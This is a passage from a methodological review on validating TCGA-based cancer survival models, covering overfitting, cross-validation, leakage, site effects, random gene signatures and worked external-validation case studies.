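A model fits both real patterns and coincidences in the development data. The coincidences raise the C-index there but do not improve predictions for other patients. Optimism is the resulting gap in performance between the development data and new patients, and it grows with the number of candidate variables. Among 20,000 genes with no effect on survival, about 1,000 will still be associated with it at p < 0.05.

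Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues (2025), in *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, simulated patients modelled on a head and neck cancer cohort. Each patient had 15,000 gene values, and 200 of the genes influenced relapse or death. A model that used the true coefficients had a three-year AUC of 0.82. They then fitted penalised Cox models to samples of different sizes and tested them on 1,000 further simulated patients. The mean AUC was 0.50 for models fitted to 100 patients, 0.55 for 500 and 0.60 for 1,000.

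So models fitted to 100 patients were no better than chance, although the genes did carry information. The simulated genes were independent of one another. Real genes vary together, which makes their signal easier to find, so models fitted to 100 real patients probably do somewhat better.

### Splitting, cross-validation and the bootstrap

Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues used the same simulated data to compare several ways of estimating performance without outside patients. The table gives the mean three-year AUC for LASSO-type models, with the standard deviation across simulated datasets in brackets.

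| Method | 100 patients | 500 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated patients (the target) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Single 70/30 split | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.06) | 0.58 (0.04) |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.61 (0.03) |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| Bootstrap models tested on the whole cohort | 0.82 (0.04) | 0.77 (0.07) | 0.73 (0.06) |
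| 0.632+ bootstrap | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.02) | 0.56 (0.02) |

A single split estimates the performance of one model fitted to 70% of the patients. The estimate is right on average but depends on which patients land in the test set. With 100 patients, its standard deviation is 0.12, so about one useless model in six would score above 0.62.

Five-fold cross-validation fits five models and tests each on a different fifth of the patients. It estimates how well the fitting procedure works when it is given 80% of the data. Developers then fit the model they publish to all the patients, so it is not one of the five that were tested.

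Most procedures also have settings to choose, such as the strength of the LASSO penalty. If developers pick the setting with the best cross-validated result and then report that result, it is too high because they selected it for being high. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the setting in an inner loop, run only on the training patients, and testing the resulting model in an outer loop on patients the inner loop never used. *Immune hub genes and a proof-of-concept prognostic signature in EBV-associated gastric carcinoma* describes a careful version with five outer and five inner folds, which also calculates the means and standard deviations for scaling in each outer training fold and applies them unchanged to the test fold.

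The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the cohort, with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and about 37% not at all. Researchers refit the model in each of many such samples and compute

corrected C-index = A − (B − T)

where A is the final model's C-index in its own development patients, B is the bootstrap models' average C-index in their own samples, and T is their average in the original cohort. The difference B − T is the estimated optimism. For a model with a handful of clinical variables, A might be 0.70, B 0.71 and T 0.69, which gives a corrected value of 0.68.

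This correction fails with thousands of genes. If the models fit their own data almost perfectly, A and B are both close to 1, so they cancel and the corrected value is close to T. But T is too high, because about 63% of the patients used to calculate it were also in the bootstrap sample. In the fifth row of the table, T was 0.82 for models whose real AUC was 0.50. The 0.632+ version, which gives more weight to the patients left out of each bootstrap sample, avoided this error, but its estimates were slightly too low at the larger sample sizes.

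Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues recommend k-fold or nested cross-validation for penalised models with many genes. Developers can repeat either method with different random folds and average the results, which makes the estimate less dependent on a single random split but does not add events.

### Choosing genes before splitting

As with imputation, every step that uses the outcome has to happen inside the training folds. The most common mistake is to pick the genes most associated with survival in the whole cohort, then split the patients and fit a model to those genes.

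Suppose a dataset has values for 20,000 genes in 100 patients, half of whom died, and every value is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in a gene's average value between patients who died and patients who lived has a standard error of 0.2. By chance alone, the 20 largest differences will average about 0.71 in size. If researchers choose these 20 genes using all 100 patients, the differences will also be present in whichever patients they later set aside for testing.

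Adding up the 20 genes, each with the appropriate sign, separates the two groups' mean scores by 20 × 0.71 = 14.2. The score's standard deviation within each group is √20 = 4.5, so the groups are 3.2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.99. The same calculation for larger cohorts gives the following results.

| Patients | Held-out AUC, genes chosen on all patients | Held-out AUC, genes chosen on training patients only |
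|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Most TCGA cohorts have between 100 and 500 patients. Real data usually contain some true signal and correlated genes, so the inflation is smaller than in this example, but a reader can't tell how much of a published C-index is real.

In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Multi-Omics-Based Breast Cancer Prediction*, a study of 549 TCGA breast cancer patients, Paudel and Baduwal (2026) followed good practice by choosing the best 300 of 1,687 molecular variables separately in each training fold. Their models predicted whether a tumour had the oestrogen receptor, which is easier than predicting survival because the variables included the gene for the receptor.

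Resampling often repeats only some of the modelling steps. *Transcriptomic and Single-Nucleus Characterization of a Tumor Microenvironment-Associated Four-Gene Score* reports a model of oesophageal cancer survival with 1,000 bootstrap samples and 100 rounds of nested cross-validation. Each bootstrap sample repeated the LASSO step but started from a fixed set of 879 candidate genes, which came from an analysis of the same cohort. How much optimism this adds depends on that analysis. A comparison of tumours with normal tissue does not use survival and should add little, whereas a screen for genes associated with survival could add a great deal.

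Researchers can expose most of these errors by randomly shuffling the outcomes among the patients and rerunning the whole analysis from the first step. A sound procedure then gives an average C-index of about 0.5, while the faulty procedure in the example above would still give 0.99.

### How many events a model needs

An old rule of thumb asks for ten events for each candidate variable. By that rule, the 151 deaths in TCGA's breast cancer cohort support 15 candidates, and the 10 deaths in its prostate cohort support one. Newer formulas calculate the number of patients needed to keep overfitting below a chosen level. For a model with p candidate variables,

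n = p / [(S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S)]

where S is the calibration slope that developers are willing to accept on new patients, usually 0.9, and R² is the share of the variation in outcome that they expect the model to explain. With an R² of 0.1 the formula gives about 85 patients per candidate variable. TCGA's 514 lung adenocarcinoma patients would support six candidates, and a model that started from 20,000 genes would need 1.7 million patients.

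The proportion of patients who have the event matters because it limits R². For a yes-or-no outcome, the maximum R² is 0.63 if 20% of patients have the event and 0.33 if 5% do. A model that reaches 15% of the maximum then needs about 90 patients per variable in the first case, including 18 with the event, and 178 in the second, including 9 with the event. No fixed number of events per variable is therefore right for every disease.

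p includes every variable the developers considered, even those dropped during selection. For a four-gene score chosen from 20,000 genes, p is 20,000. Penalised regression shrinks the coefficients and can handle more candidates than the formula allows, but the simulation above shows that it doesn't solve the problem. If developers shorten the list of candidate genes beforehand, they should base the choice on research on other patients.

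### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test patients has reached the model before the test. One form is selecting genes using data from all patients, including those in the test set. Other forms are often harder to notice, though most leave some evidence.

| Form | How it happens | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing on the whole dataset | Researchers normalise, impute or select genes before splitting | Shuffled outcomes remain predictable; important variables barely vary in the raw data |
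| Repeated samples | Samples from one patient fall in both training and test sets | Shared patient codes; performance drops after a split by patient |
| Tuning on the test set | Researchers compare models, cut-offs or random splits on the test patients | The paper reports the best of many results and has no untouched data |
| Pretraining on TCGA | Developers start from a model that has already seen the test patients | Results are better for patients in the pretraining data than for others |

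One damaging case of leakage through preprocessing involved models that predicted cancer type rather than prognosis. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models could identify most cancer types from traces of microbes in 17,625 TCGA samples, with accuracies mostly between 95% and 100%. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues found in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) that many of the supposed microbial sequences were human and that the normalisation had created a signal where none existed.

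The clearest example is the virus *Hepandensovirus*. It was the most important variable in a model that recognised adrenal cancer, although only one of the 17,625 samples contained any of its sequences. Normalisation had turned the zeros of 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours into the same number, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low, so a single cutoff could separate most adrenal tumours from nearly all other samples.

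Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, trace the error to how TCGA distributed its sequencing. All the data for ten cancer types came from one centre, so a correction for centre also carried information about cancer type. *Nature* retracted the paper containing the error in June 2024. Anyone can catch this kind of leak by checking the raw values of a model's most important variables.

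Repeated samples are easier to prevent. TCGA may hold several samples from one patient, including normal tissue and metastases. The second field of each sample code identifies the contributing hospital and the third identifies the patient, so researchers should split by patient code or keep one sample per patient. Some downloads also merge cohorts, such as glioblastoma with lower-grade glioma, so a model fitted to the merged file has been trained on patients from both. TCGA patients can appear in other datasets too. *A cross-cohort computational framework to trace tumor tissue-of-origin based on RNA sequencing* describes removing patients from an International Cancer Genome Consortium dataset because they were also in TCGA.

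Tuning on the test set inflates performance estimates because researchers keep the best of several results that vary by chance. In the simulation with 100 patients, the AUC from a single split had a standard deviation of 0.12. If researchers try ten useless models whose results are independent, the best will have an AUC of about 0.68 on average. Trying ten random splits and publishing the best has a similar effect. An external dataset doesn't prevent this if researchers also tune on it, as Deng and Zhang did with their outside cohorts.

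### Pretrained models that have already seen TCGA

Many developers now adapt a foundation model to their task instead of training a network from scratch. A foundation model is a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of data. That collection often includes TCGA because TCGA is so widely used.

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) matched TCGA patient codes between the training data and the test sets of models that answer questions about tumour slides. One widely used training set contained 83% to 100% of the patients in each of four test sets. Another pair of datasets shared no patients, but every hospital in the test set also appeared in the training set.

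They then ran one published model on a test set that included both patients from its training data and new patients. For endometrial cancer, it answered 67.4% of questions correctly for the training patients and 61.1% for the new ones. The gap ranged from 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points across the four subsets they report. Higher accuracy on training patients is plausible, but the groups of new patients were small, with 14 to 58 slides each, and two of the subsets overlap. The 95% confidence interval for the endometrial cancer gap runs from about −11 to +24 points.

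These results come from diagnostic tasks on slide images, and survival models may behave differently. A network trained on TCGA data without outcomes can't have memorised who died, but it may have learned to recognise particular patients and hospitals, which makes later fitting on the same patients easier. Zhang and colleagues traced only the last stage of training, so their figures are a lower limit.

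Some researchers now avoid testing foundation models on data they were trained on. *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (2025) predicts TCGA survival using only foundation models that were not trained on TCGA. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) describes a gene expression model whose collection of patient cohorts contains no TCGA samples, so TCGA can be used for testing. If a supplier doesn't disclose its training data, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting possible overlap with the test data as unresolved, not as proven contamination.

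### Keeping each hospital in one fold

A random split puts patients from the same hospital in both the training and test sets. If hospitals differ in their outcomes or in how they record them, as TCGA's breast cancer hospitals seem to, a model can predict outcomes from features that identify the hospital.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, showed that neural networks can easily identify which hospital a TCGA slide image came from. They trained networks to do this on slides from six cancer types, and the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Clinical variables alone gave an average AUC of 0.623, so the networks were mostly using features of the slides, such as the strength of the stain, rather than differences between the hospitals' patients. Standard colour corrections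 lowered the AUC only modestly.

They then predicted 58 features from the slides using two kinds of three-fold cross-validation. The ordinary kind assigned patients to folds without regard to hospital. Preserved-site cross-validation kept each hospital's patients in a single fold and used an optimisation method to balance the outcome between folds. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average with preserved-site folds. Of the 56 features that were predictable with ordinary folds, 51 had a lower AUC with preserved-site folds and 20 were no longer detectable.

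| Feature predicted from slides | Ordinary folds | Each hospital in one fold |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous subtype, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

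Models predicting features that pathologists can see, such as grade and the main breast cancer subtypes, lost little or no performance. Survival models were weak to begin with, and the one for squamous lung cancer lost its predictive ability. Keeping each hospital's patients in the same fold is a strict test, because it also removes real biological associations that exist at only one hospital. It can also produce unbalanced folds if one hospital supplied most of the patients with a given feature, as happened in colorectal cancer.

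There is less evidence for molecular data. RNA measurements are probably less affected by hospital differences than slides are, because a few central laboratories sequenced the samples, whereas many hospitals stained their own slides. But hospitals still froze the tissue, chose the patients and recorded the outcomes. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, a study of platelet RNA as a blood test, reports a hospital effect that researchers could not remove without losing performance. Two locked classifiers had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54 on 73 new people from one centre, using the same laboratory protocol. That study did not use TCGA or predict survival.

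*In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* describes two useful checks for expression models within TCGA. The first applies the equivalent of Howard's test to molecular data by holding out whole hospitals, which was feasible for 49 of the 64 prediction tasks. The second is a site-only predictor, which gives each test patient the average outcome of the training patients from the same hospital. If the site-only predictor reaches a C-index of 0.60 and the gene model reaches 0.62, the genes have added very little.

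A rougher check, which takes minutes, is to test whether hospital is associated with the model's labels or inputs. *MLHeatmap* tabulates the source hospitals of 511 TCGA colorectal RNA samples from 28 sites and tests whether hospital is associated with the molecular subtype the model predicts. *Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology* describes training a classifier to predict the hospital from the gene groups used in the study. A high AUC is a warning, but the hospital signal is harmful only if outcomes also differ between hospitals.

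### Random genes also predict survival

Even a perfectly conducted test can mislead if it addresses the wrong question. Papers on gene signatures usually test whether a signature predicts survival at all, and take a positive result as evidence that its biological theme drives the cancer.

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested gene expression signatures on data from 295 Dutch breast cancer patients. Three signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells and one for social defeat in mice, were all significantly associated with survival. So were more than 90% of the random sets of over 100 genes, and 26% of single genes.

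They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set.

Proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, explains why both published and random signatures are associated with survival. Fast-growing breast tumours have worse outcomes, and cell division changes the activity of thousands of genes. Venet and colleagues built a proliferation index from genes whose activity in normal tissue rises and falls with that of *PCNA*, a gene involved in copying DNA. In the breast tumours, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with this index. Adjusting for it removed nearly all of the association with survival for both types of signature. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough to remove the association, because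 so many other genes are also correlated with proliferation.

Larger sets do better because averaging reduces the noise from individual genes. If each gene has a correlation of only 0.2 with proliferation and the genes are otherwise unrelated, the average of 10 genes has a correlation of 0.54 with proliferation, and the average of 100 has a correlation of 0.90. Almost any large set of genes therefore measures how fast the tumour is growing.

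In *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, Shimoni (2018) repeated the analysis on 34 TCGA datasets using 5,000 random sets of 64 genes. If gene expression were unrelated to survival, about 5% of the sets would be significant.

| TCGA cohort | Significant random sets | After adjusting for proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-cell kidney | 82% | 68% |
| Lower-grade glioma | 80% | 66% |
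| Bladder | 55% | 51% |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 45% | 19% |
| Pancreas | 43% | 6% |
| Liver | 34% | 4% |
| Breast | 21% | 14% |
| Ovary | 4% | 4% |

Proliferation explains the effect in pancreatic and liver cancer but not in most of the others. Shimoni suggests that some cohorts mix subtypes with different outcomes, so most genes are associated with subtype and therefore with survival. The glioma figures are consistent with Yasar and colleagues' finding that about half of all genes were associated with survival in that disease.

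The remedy is a random-signature control, which tests whether the chosen genes predict survival better than random ones. Researchers draw, say, 1,000 random gene sets of the same size as their signature, fit and test each one the same way, and report where their signature ranks. If it beats only 60% of the random sets, its p-value against them is 0.40, even if its survival curves separate patients well. A signature that fails this test may still predict survival, but an existing measure of proliferation or subtype, such as tumour grade, could be cheaper and just as good.

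### Many papers, the same patients

Thousands of papers have developed models on TCGA's patients, and each tests its model as if nobody had looked at the data before. *Long non-coding RNAs and their potential role in predicting immunotherapy response* (Alshamlani, Alrowaydan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of signatures made from RNA that does not code for protein. Twenty-eight of the studies relied on public datasets. Seven developed a bladder cancer signature wholly or partly on the same TCGA cohort of about 400 patients. Three tested their signature only on random subsets of the development cohort.

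Testing a signature on a random half of the same cohort is also weak validation, because random gene sets often pass the same test. Shimoni split each TCGA cohort in two at random and counted how many random gene sets were significantly associated with survival in both halves. If gene expression and survival were unrelated, about 0.25% of the sets would pass by chance. In fact, 12% passed in bladder cancer and 52% in clear-cell kidney cancer.

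Reuse also makes selective publication more harmful. If 20 groups each test a useless signature at the 5% level, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and a successful result is the most likely to be published. Researchers also choose their themes after reading earlier TCGA papers, so even a separate test fold may have influenced the choice of genes. Reusing outside cohorts causes the same problems. At least ten of the 31 studies used the same trial dataset of 348 patients, mostly for validation.

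Shared benchmarks can reduce this problem by preventing researchers from picking a favourable split. SurvBoard, which *GeneICL* (2026) uses to test its expression model, fixes the preprocessing, splits and evaluation for 28 cancer survival datasets from TCGA and three other programmes. However, results on these fixed splits will also become optimistic if enough groups adjust their methods to them.

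### When cross-validation is a good enough guide

Despite these problems, performance within TCGA can be useful for choosing between models. Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024) studied the common belief in genomics that a shorter list of genes will transfer better to new data than a longer list with slightly better cross-validation results. They trained models to predict from a tumour's gene expression whether a cancer gene was mutated. For each cancer gene, they compared the model that performed best on held-out data with the smallest model that performed within one standard error of it. The best models typically used about 100 genes and the smallest about 10.

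| Training data | Test data | Best model did better | Smaller model did better | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA tumours | Cancer cell lines | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Cancer cell lines | TCGA tumours | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| All but one TCGA cancer type | The remaining type | 135 | 130 | 26 |

The differences were not statistically significant, so smaller models had no general advantage. Results were similar for neural networks, except that very small networks transferred poorly. Crawford and colleagues conclude that developers who can't test on outside data should choose the model that performs best on held-out data or in cross-validation.

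This is good evidence, but on a narrower question than most developers face. The study drew on 9,074 TCGA tumours, and its outcome was whether a gene is mutated, which has a definite answer. Mutations also often have a strong effect on expression. Survival models have a few hundred patients, many of them censored, and an outcome that depends on treatment, age and follow-up as well as the tumour. With so few events, differences in C-index between candidate models are often smaller than the noise, and the selected genes can change from one resample to the next.

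The study also compared models. Cross-validation can do this fairly even when all of its estimates are too high. Models trained on cell lines generally performed worse on tumours than on other cell lines, but their cross-validation results were a reasonable guide to which model to pick. A developer can therefore use cross-validation to choose between a 10-gene and a 100-gene score, but should not expect the chosen score's C-index to be as high in another hospital.

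## Testing the unchanged model in external cohorts

To measure how the chosen model performs elsewhere, researchers need external validation, in which they apply the model unchanged to a new cohort and compare its predictions with the patients' outcomes.

### Time, place and laboratory

Temporal validation uses patients treated later at the same hospitals, which shows whether the model still works after treatment and diagnosis have changed. Geographical validation uses patients from other hospitals or countries. Laboratory validation uses different equipment or a different kind of tissue, such as formalin-fixed blocks instead of frozen tumours.

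Most public cohorts differ from the training data in hospitals, years and equipment all at once, as when researchers test a TCGA bladder cancer score on microarray data from Korea. A good result is then fairly convincing, but it is hard to tell which difference caused a bad one. A laboratory can isolate the effect of equipment by measuring the same tumours with both methods, and a hospital can isolate the effect of time by testing the model on its own recent patients.

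### Planning the test

A sound external test follows these steps:

1. Lock the model and save it to a file, with the baseline survival if it predicts probabilities.
2. Choose the cohort, the endpoint and the main performance measure before analysing any outcomes, and record the choice with a date, preferably in a public registry.
3. Check that no patient in the new cohort contributed to the model.
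4. Calculate how many events the test needs.
5. Compute every patient's score from the saved file.
6. Report every planned result with its 95% confidence interval, including the unfavourable ones.

The second step matters because a public dataset allows many ways to run the test. For example, three endpoints, two cut-offs and two versions of the expression data make 12 possible analyses. Reporting only the best of them inflates the result, just as tuning on the test set does.

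Patient overlap is easy to miss when developers use a web tool to choose genes. Kaplan-Meier Plotter shows whether a gene's expression is associated with survival in pooled public data. *Survival analysis across the entire transcriptome identifies biomarkers* (Győrffy, 2021) describes building such a database for breast cancer from the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public archive of expression datasets. The breast cancer study *Integrated Multi-Omics and Spatial Transcriptomics Reveal GUK1 as a Prognostic Biomarker* warns that the tool's data may overlap with TCGA. A developer who chooses genes with the tool and then tests the score on a GEO cohort may be testing it on patients whose data were used to choose the genes. Developers can prevent this by listing the accession numbers of the datasets used in every step, including those inside web tools.

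### How many events the test needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and measured how six published models performed in each. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, they recommend at least 100 events for external validation, and ideally 200 or more.

A formula for the standard error of the C-index shows what these numbers achieve. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death within three years,

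SE² = C(1 − C) · [1 + (n/2 − 1) · ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / [n² · p · (1 − p)]

where n is the number of patients and p is the share who have the event. The table applies it to a model with a C-index of 0.65 in a cohort where 30% of patients die. With censored data the intervals are only approximate.

| Events | Patients | 95% confidence interval for a C-index of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
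| 50 | 167 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 333 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 667 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

With 30 events, the test can barely distinguish a modest model from a useless one or from a very good one.

Many studies report a hazard ratio per standard deviation of the score. The number of events needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at p < 0.05 is about 7.84 divided by the square of the ratio's natural logarithm. That is 48 events for a hazard ratio of 1.5, 114 for 1.3, and 236 for 1.2.

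Testing a model's calibration takes more data than testing how well it ranks patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. The simulated model was perfectly calibrated, but a single study of this size could make it look miscalibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% between studies, and at a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

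Riley and colleagues therefore regard 100 events as a starting point and recommend calculating the sample size for each model. Researchers specify the expected event rate and C-index, the spread of predicted risks and the desired width of each confidence interval. The free R and Stata package pmvalsampsize then calculates the number of patients needed for each performance measure, and the study needs the largest of these numbers. *External validation of clinical prediction models* describes a simulation-based version and warns that even 200 events can give imprecise results, especially for calibration.

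### The usual public cohorts

Researchers who validate TCGA models tend to use the same few sources. Identifiers that start with GSE refer to datasets in GEO.

| Cohort | Patients | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METABRIC | 1,974 with breast cancer and a subtype label | Microarray data; clinical variables that differ from TCGA's |
| GSE39582 | 579 with colorectal cancer | Microarray data |
| GSE72094 | 442 US lung adenocarcinoma samples | Few patients followed for five years |
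| GSE31210 | 246 Japanese lung samples, mostly early-stage adenocarcinoma | Few deaths |
| GSE41613 | 97 with oral cancer | 51 deaths |
| IMvigor210 | 348 with advanced bladder cancer | All received the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab, so there is no comparison group |
| CPTAC | About 100 for each cancer type | Small cohorts, assembled mainly to study proteins |

Clinical variables often do not match between datasets. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, coded METABRIC's clinical records as 69 variables and found a defensible counterpart in TCGA for only 16. TCGA lacks, for example, the Nottingham Prognostic Index, which combines tumour size, grade and lymph node status. Follow-up also differs. Among the patients in their survival analysis, 65% of the METABRIC group had died, against 14% of the TCGA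 group.

Researchers may also use an external cohort without testing the model's predictions in it. In *Transcriptome-Based Six-Gene Fatty Acid Metabolism Signature for Prognosis and Predicted Immunotherapy Response*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used CPTAC data only to check that the proteins made from the signature's genes were scarcer in lung tumours than in normal lung. They point out that this does not validate the score's prognostic performance.

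### A bladder cancer score in six outside cohorts

Chang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *A Programmed Cell Death Protein 1 Pathway-Derived Prognostic Transcriptomic Signature*, give an unusually complete account of an external test that failed. They began with 68 genes from pathways around PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells and that several cancer drugs target. The activity of nine of these genes differed clearly between TCGA's bladder tumours and 19 samples of normal bladder. A LASSO Cox regression kept seven of the nine.

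Among 404 TCGA patients, 177 of whom died, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with a 30% higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.30, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.45). After adjustment for age, sex and stage, the hazard ratio was 1.24.

| Model in TCGA | C-index |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and stage | 0.630 |
| Seven-gene score | 0.618 |
| Age, sex, stage and score | 0.664 |
| Age, sex, stage and score, corrected for optimism with the score held fixed | 0.658 |
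| Gene score, corrected for optimism by repeating the gene selection | 0.577 |

In the first four rows, the score appears to add a modest 0.035 to the C-index. The correction for optimism barely lowers the total, but it treated the score as an ordinary variable like age, even though the regression had chosen the score's genes and coefficients using the same patients.

Chang and colleagues repeated the LASSO step in 500 bootstrap samples, starting each time from the nine candidate genes. LASSO selected the published set of seven in only 3.0% of samples. *TRIB3* appeared in 91% of the models. *GRAP2*, which is in the published score, appeared in 52%, about as often as *PIK3R1* (53%), which is not. The corrected C-index of 0.577 for the gene score is the best internal estimate of how well this procedure ranks new patients.

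They then fixed the coefficients and calculation method and applied the score to six outside cohorts. Their main test used GSE13507, with death from bladder cancer as the endpoint.

| Cohort | Patients | Deaths | Measured by | Hazard ratio per standard deviation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE13507, mostly early tumours | 165 | 32 | Microarray | 1.21 (0.83 to 1.77) |
| GSE32894, mostly early tumours | 224 | 25 | Microarray | 1.24 (0.83 to 1.86) |
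| GSE31684, muscle-invasive tumours | 93 | 65 | Microarray | 0.87 (0.65 to 1.15) |
| GSE48075, muscle-invasive tumours | 73 | 45 | Microarray | 1.14 (0.82 to 1.60) |
| IMvigor210, on immunotherapy | 348 | 232 | RNA sequencing | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| GSE176307, on immunotherapy | 88 | 57 | RNA sequencing | 1.37 (1.07 to 1.74) |

The score was not significantly associated with outcome in five of the six cohorts, but this alone is weak evidence against it. Reliably detecting a hazard ratio of 1.30 takes about 114 events, and only IMvigor210 had that many. In GSE13507, with 32 deaths, a score that worked as well as it did in TCGA would have reached significance only about a third of the time.

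The confidence intervals are more informative than the p-values. In IMvigor210 and GSE31684 they exclude 1.30, so the score did worse there than in TCGA. The intervals for GSE13507, GSE32894 and GSE48075 include both 1.00 and 1.30, so none of these cohorts is conclusive alone. Averaging the four cohorts without immunotherapy, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives a hazard ratio of about 1.06 (0.90 to 1.26) based on 167 deaths. This average is rough because the cohorts use different endpoints, but it suggests the effect outside TCGA is at most small.

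The one positive result, in GSE176307, has a p-value of 0.011. A score with no prognostic value would have a 26% chance of being significant at the 5% level at least once in six independent tests. The larger immunotherapy cohort also gave a result in the opposite direction. Chang and colleagues treat the GSE176307 result as a possible chance finding.

In GSE13507, age, sex and stage alone had a C-index of 0.885, and adding the score lowered it to 0.878. The clinical variables did much better there than in TCGA (0.630) because 103 of the 165 patients had stage I tumours, which TCGA's bladder cohort almost entirely lacks. The other patients died of bladder cancer at about 25 times the rate of those with stage I tumours.

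### Finding the cause of the failure

A score can fail in external cohorts because its original performance estimate was optimistic, or because the cohorts differ in case mix, platform or endpoint. Each cause produces different evidence, and the bladder study has enough cohorts to compare these causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Bladder score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Performance already drops when researchers repeat the whole modelling procedure in TCGA | The C-index fell from 0.618 to 0.577 |
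| Case mix | The score works in cohorts that resemble TCGA's patients | Hazard ratios were 0.87 and 1.14 in the two muscle-invasive cohorts |
| Platform | The score works where laboratories used RNA sequencing | Results were 0.91 and 1.37 in the two sequenced cohorts |
| Endpoint | The score works when the endpoint is the same as in TCGA | With overall survival in GSE13507, the hazard ratio was 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43) |

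Optimism is the best-supported explanation, and Chang and colleagues also favour it. They standardised each gene within each cohort, so a microarray that read one gene too high in every patient could not have caused the failure. Because this standardisation needs data from a whole cohort, none of the six tests shows whether a clinic could score a single patient.

The evidence against the other causes is incomplete. The patients in both sequenced cohorts were on immunotherapy, which could change how a score built from PD-1 genes relates to survival. Most of the results are also compatible with a true effect much smaller than the one in TCGA. Distinguishing these possibilities would need a large cohort of surgical patients with sequenced tumours and no immunotherapy.

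The study also shows why developers should save the complete model. The intermediate files from the original analysis were lost before peer review, and Chang and colleagues could not reproduce the LASSO fit exactly. The published coefficients can still rank patients but seem to be on the wrong scale for predicting absolute risk. If the *TRIB3* coefficient of 1.298 is taken literally, a one-standard-deviation increase in that gene's expression multiplies the hazard by 3.7, yet the same increase in the whole score multiplies it by only 1.30.

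### Oral, colorectal, breast and lung signatures

In *The Dual Face of Gingival Mesenchymal Stem Cell Paracrine Signalling*, Alqarni, Hosmani and colleagues (2026) fitted an oral cancer signature on 171 TCGA patients, 65 of whom had died. Their main test, registered in advance, applied the signature unchanged to GSE41613. The C-index was 0.562 (0.475 to 0.649), so the test did not confirm that the signature ranks patients better than chance.

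The signature had already performed poorly in internal checks. Its C-index in the development patients was 0.651, but this fell to 0.506 when Alqarni and colleagues repeated the gene selection in each cross-validation fold. They also shuffled the survival data 1,000 times and reran the procedure each time. Every run produced a signature that was "significant" in the same patients, usually with a larger hazard ratio than the real one.

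Alqarni and colleagues also fitted a second signature on all 512 TCGA head and neck cancer patients, 215 of whom had died. It performed better, with a C-index of 0.568 in cross-validation and 0.625 (0.530 to 0.708) in GSE41613. They kept the oral cancer signature as the primary analysis and reported that it had failed, because choosing between the signatures after seeing the outcomes would have defeated the purpose of registering the analysis. The second signature now needs to be tested in another cohort.

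A model can also separate tumours from normal tissue in an external cohort and still predict survival poorly. Syed, Alhayyani and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Stratified Explainable Machine Learning Identifies a Reproducible Transcriptomic Classifier*, chose ten genes that distinguish colorectal tumours from normal bowel. In an outside cohort of 18 tumours and 18 normal samples, the AUC was 0.969. The same genes had a C-index of 0.520 (0.477 to 0.565) for survival in GSE39582.

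A gene that is ten times more active in every tumour than in normal tissue separates the two perfectly, but that difference does not predict which tumours will be fatal. Because GSE39582 had about 194 deaths, the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out even a moderately useful prognostic score. Syed and colleagues therefore present their panel as a classifier, not a prognostic model.

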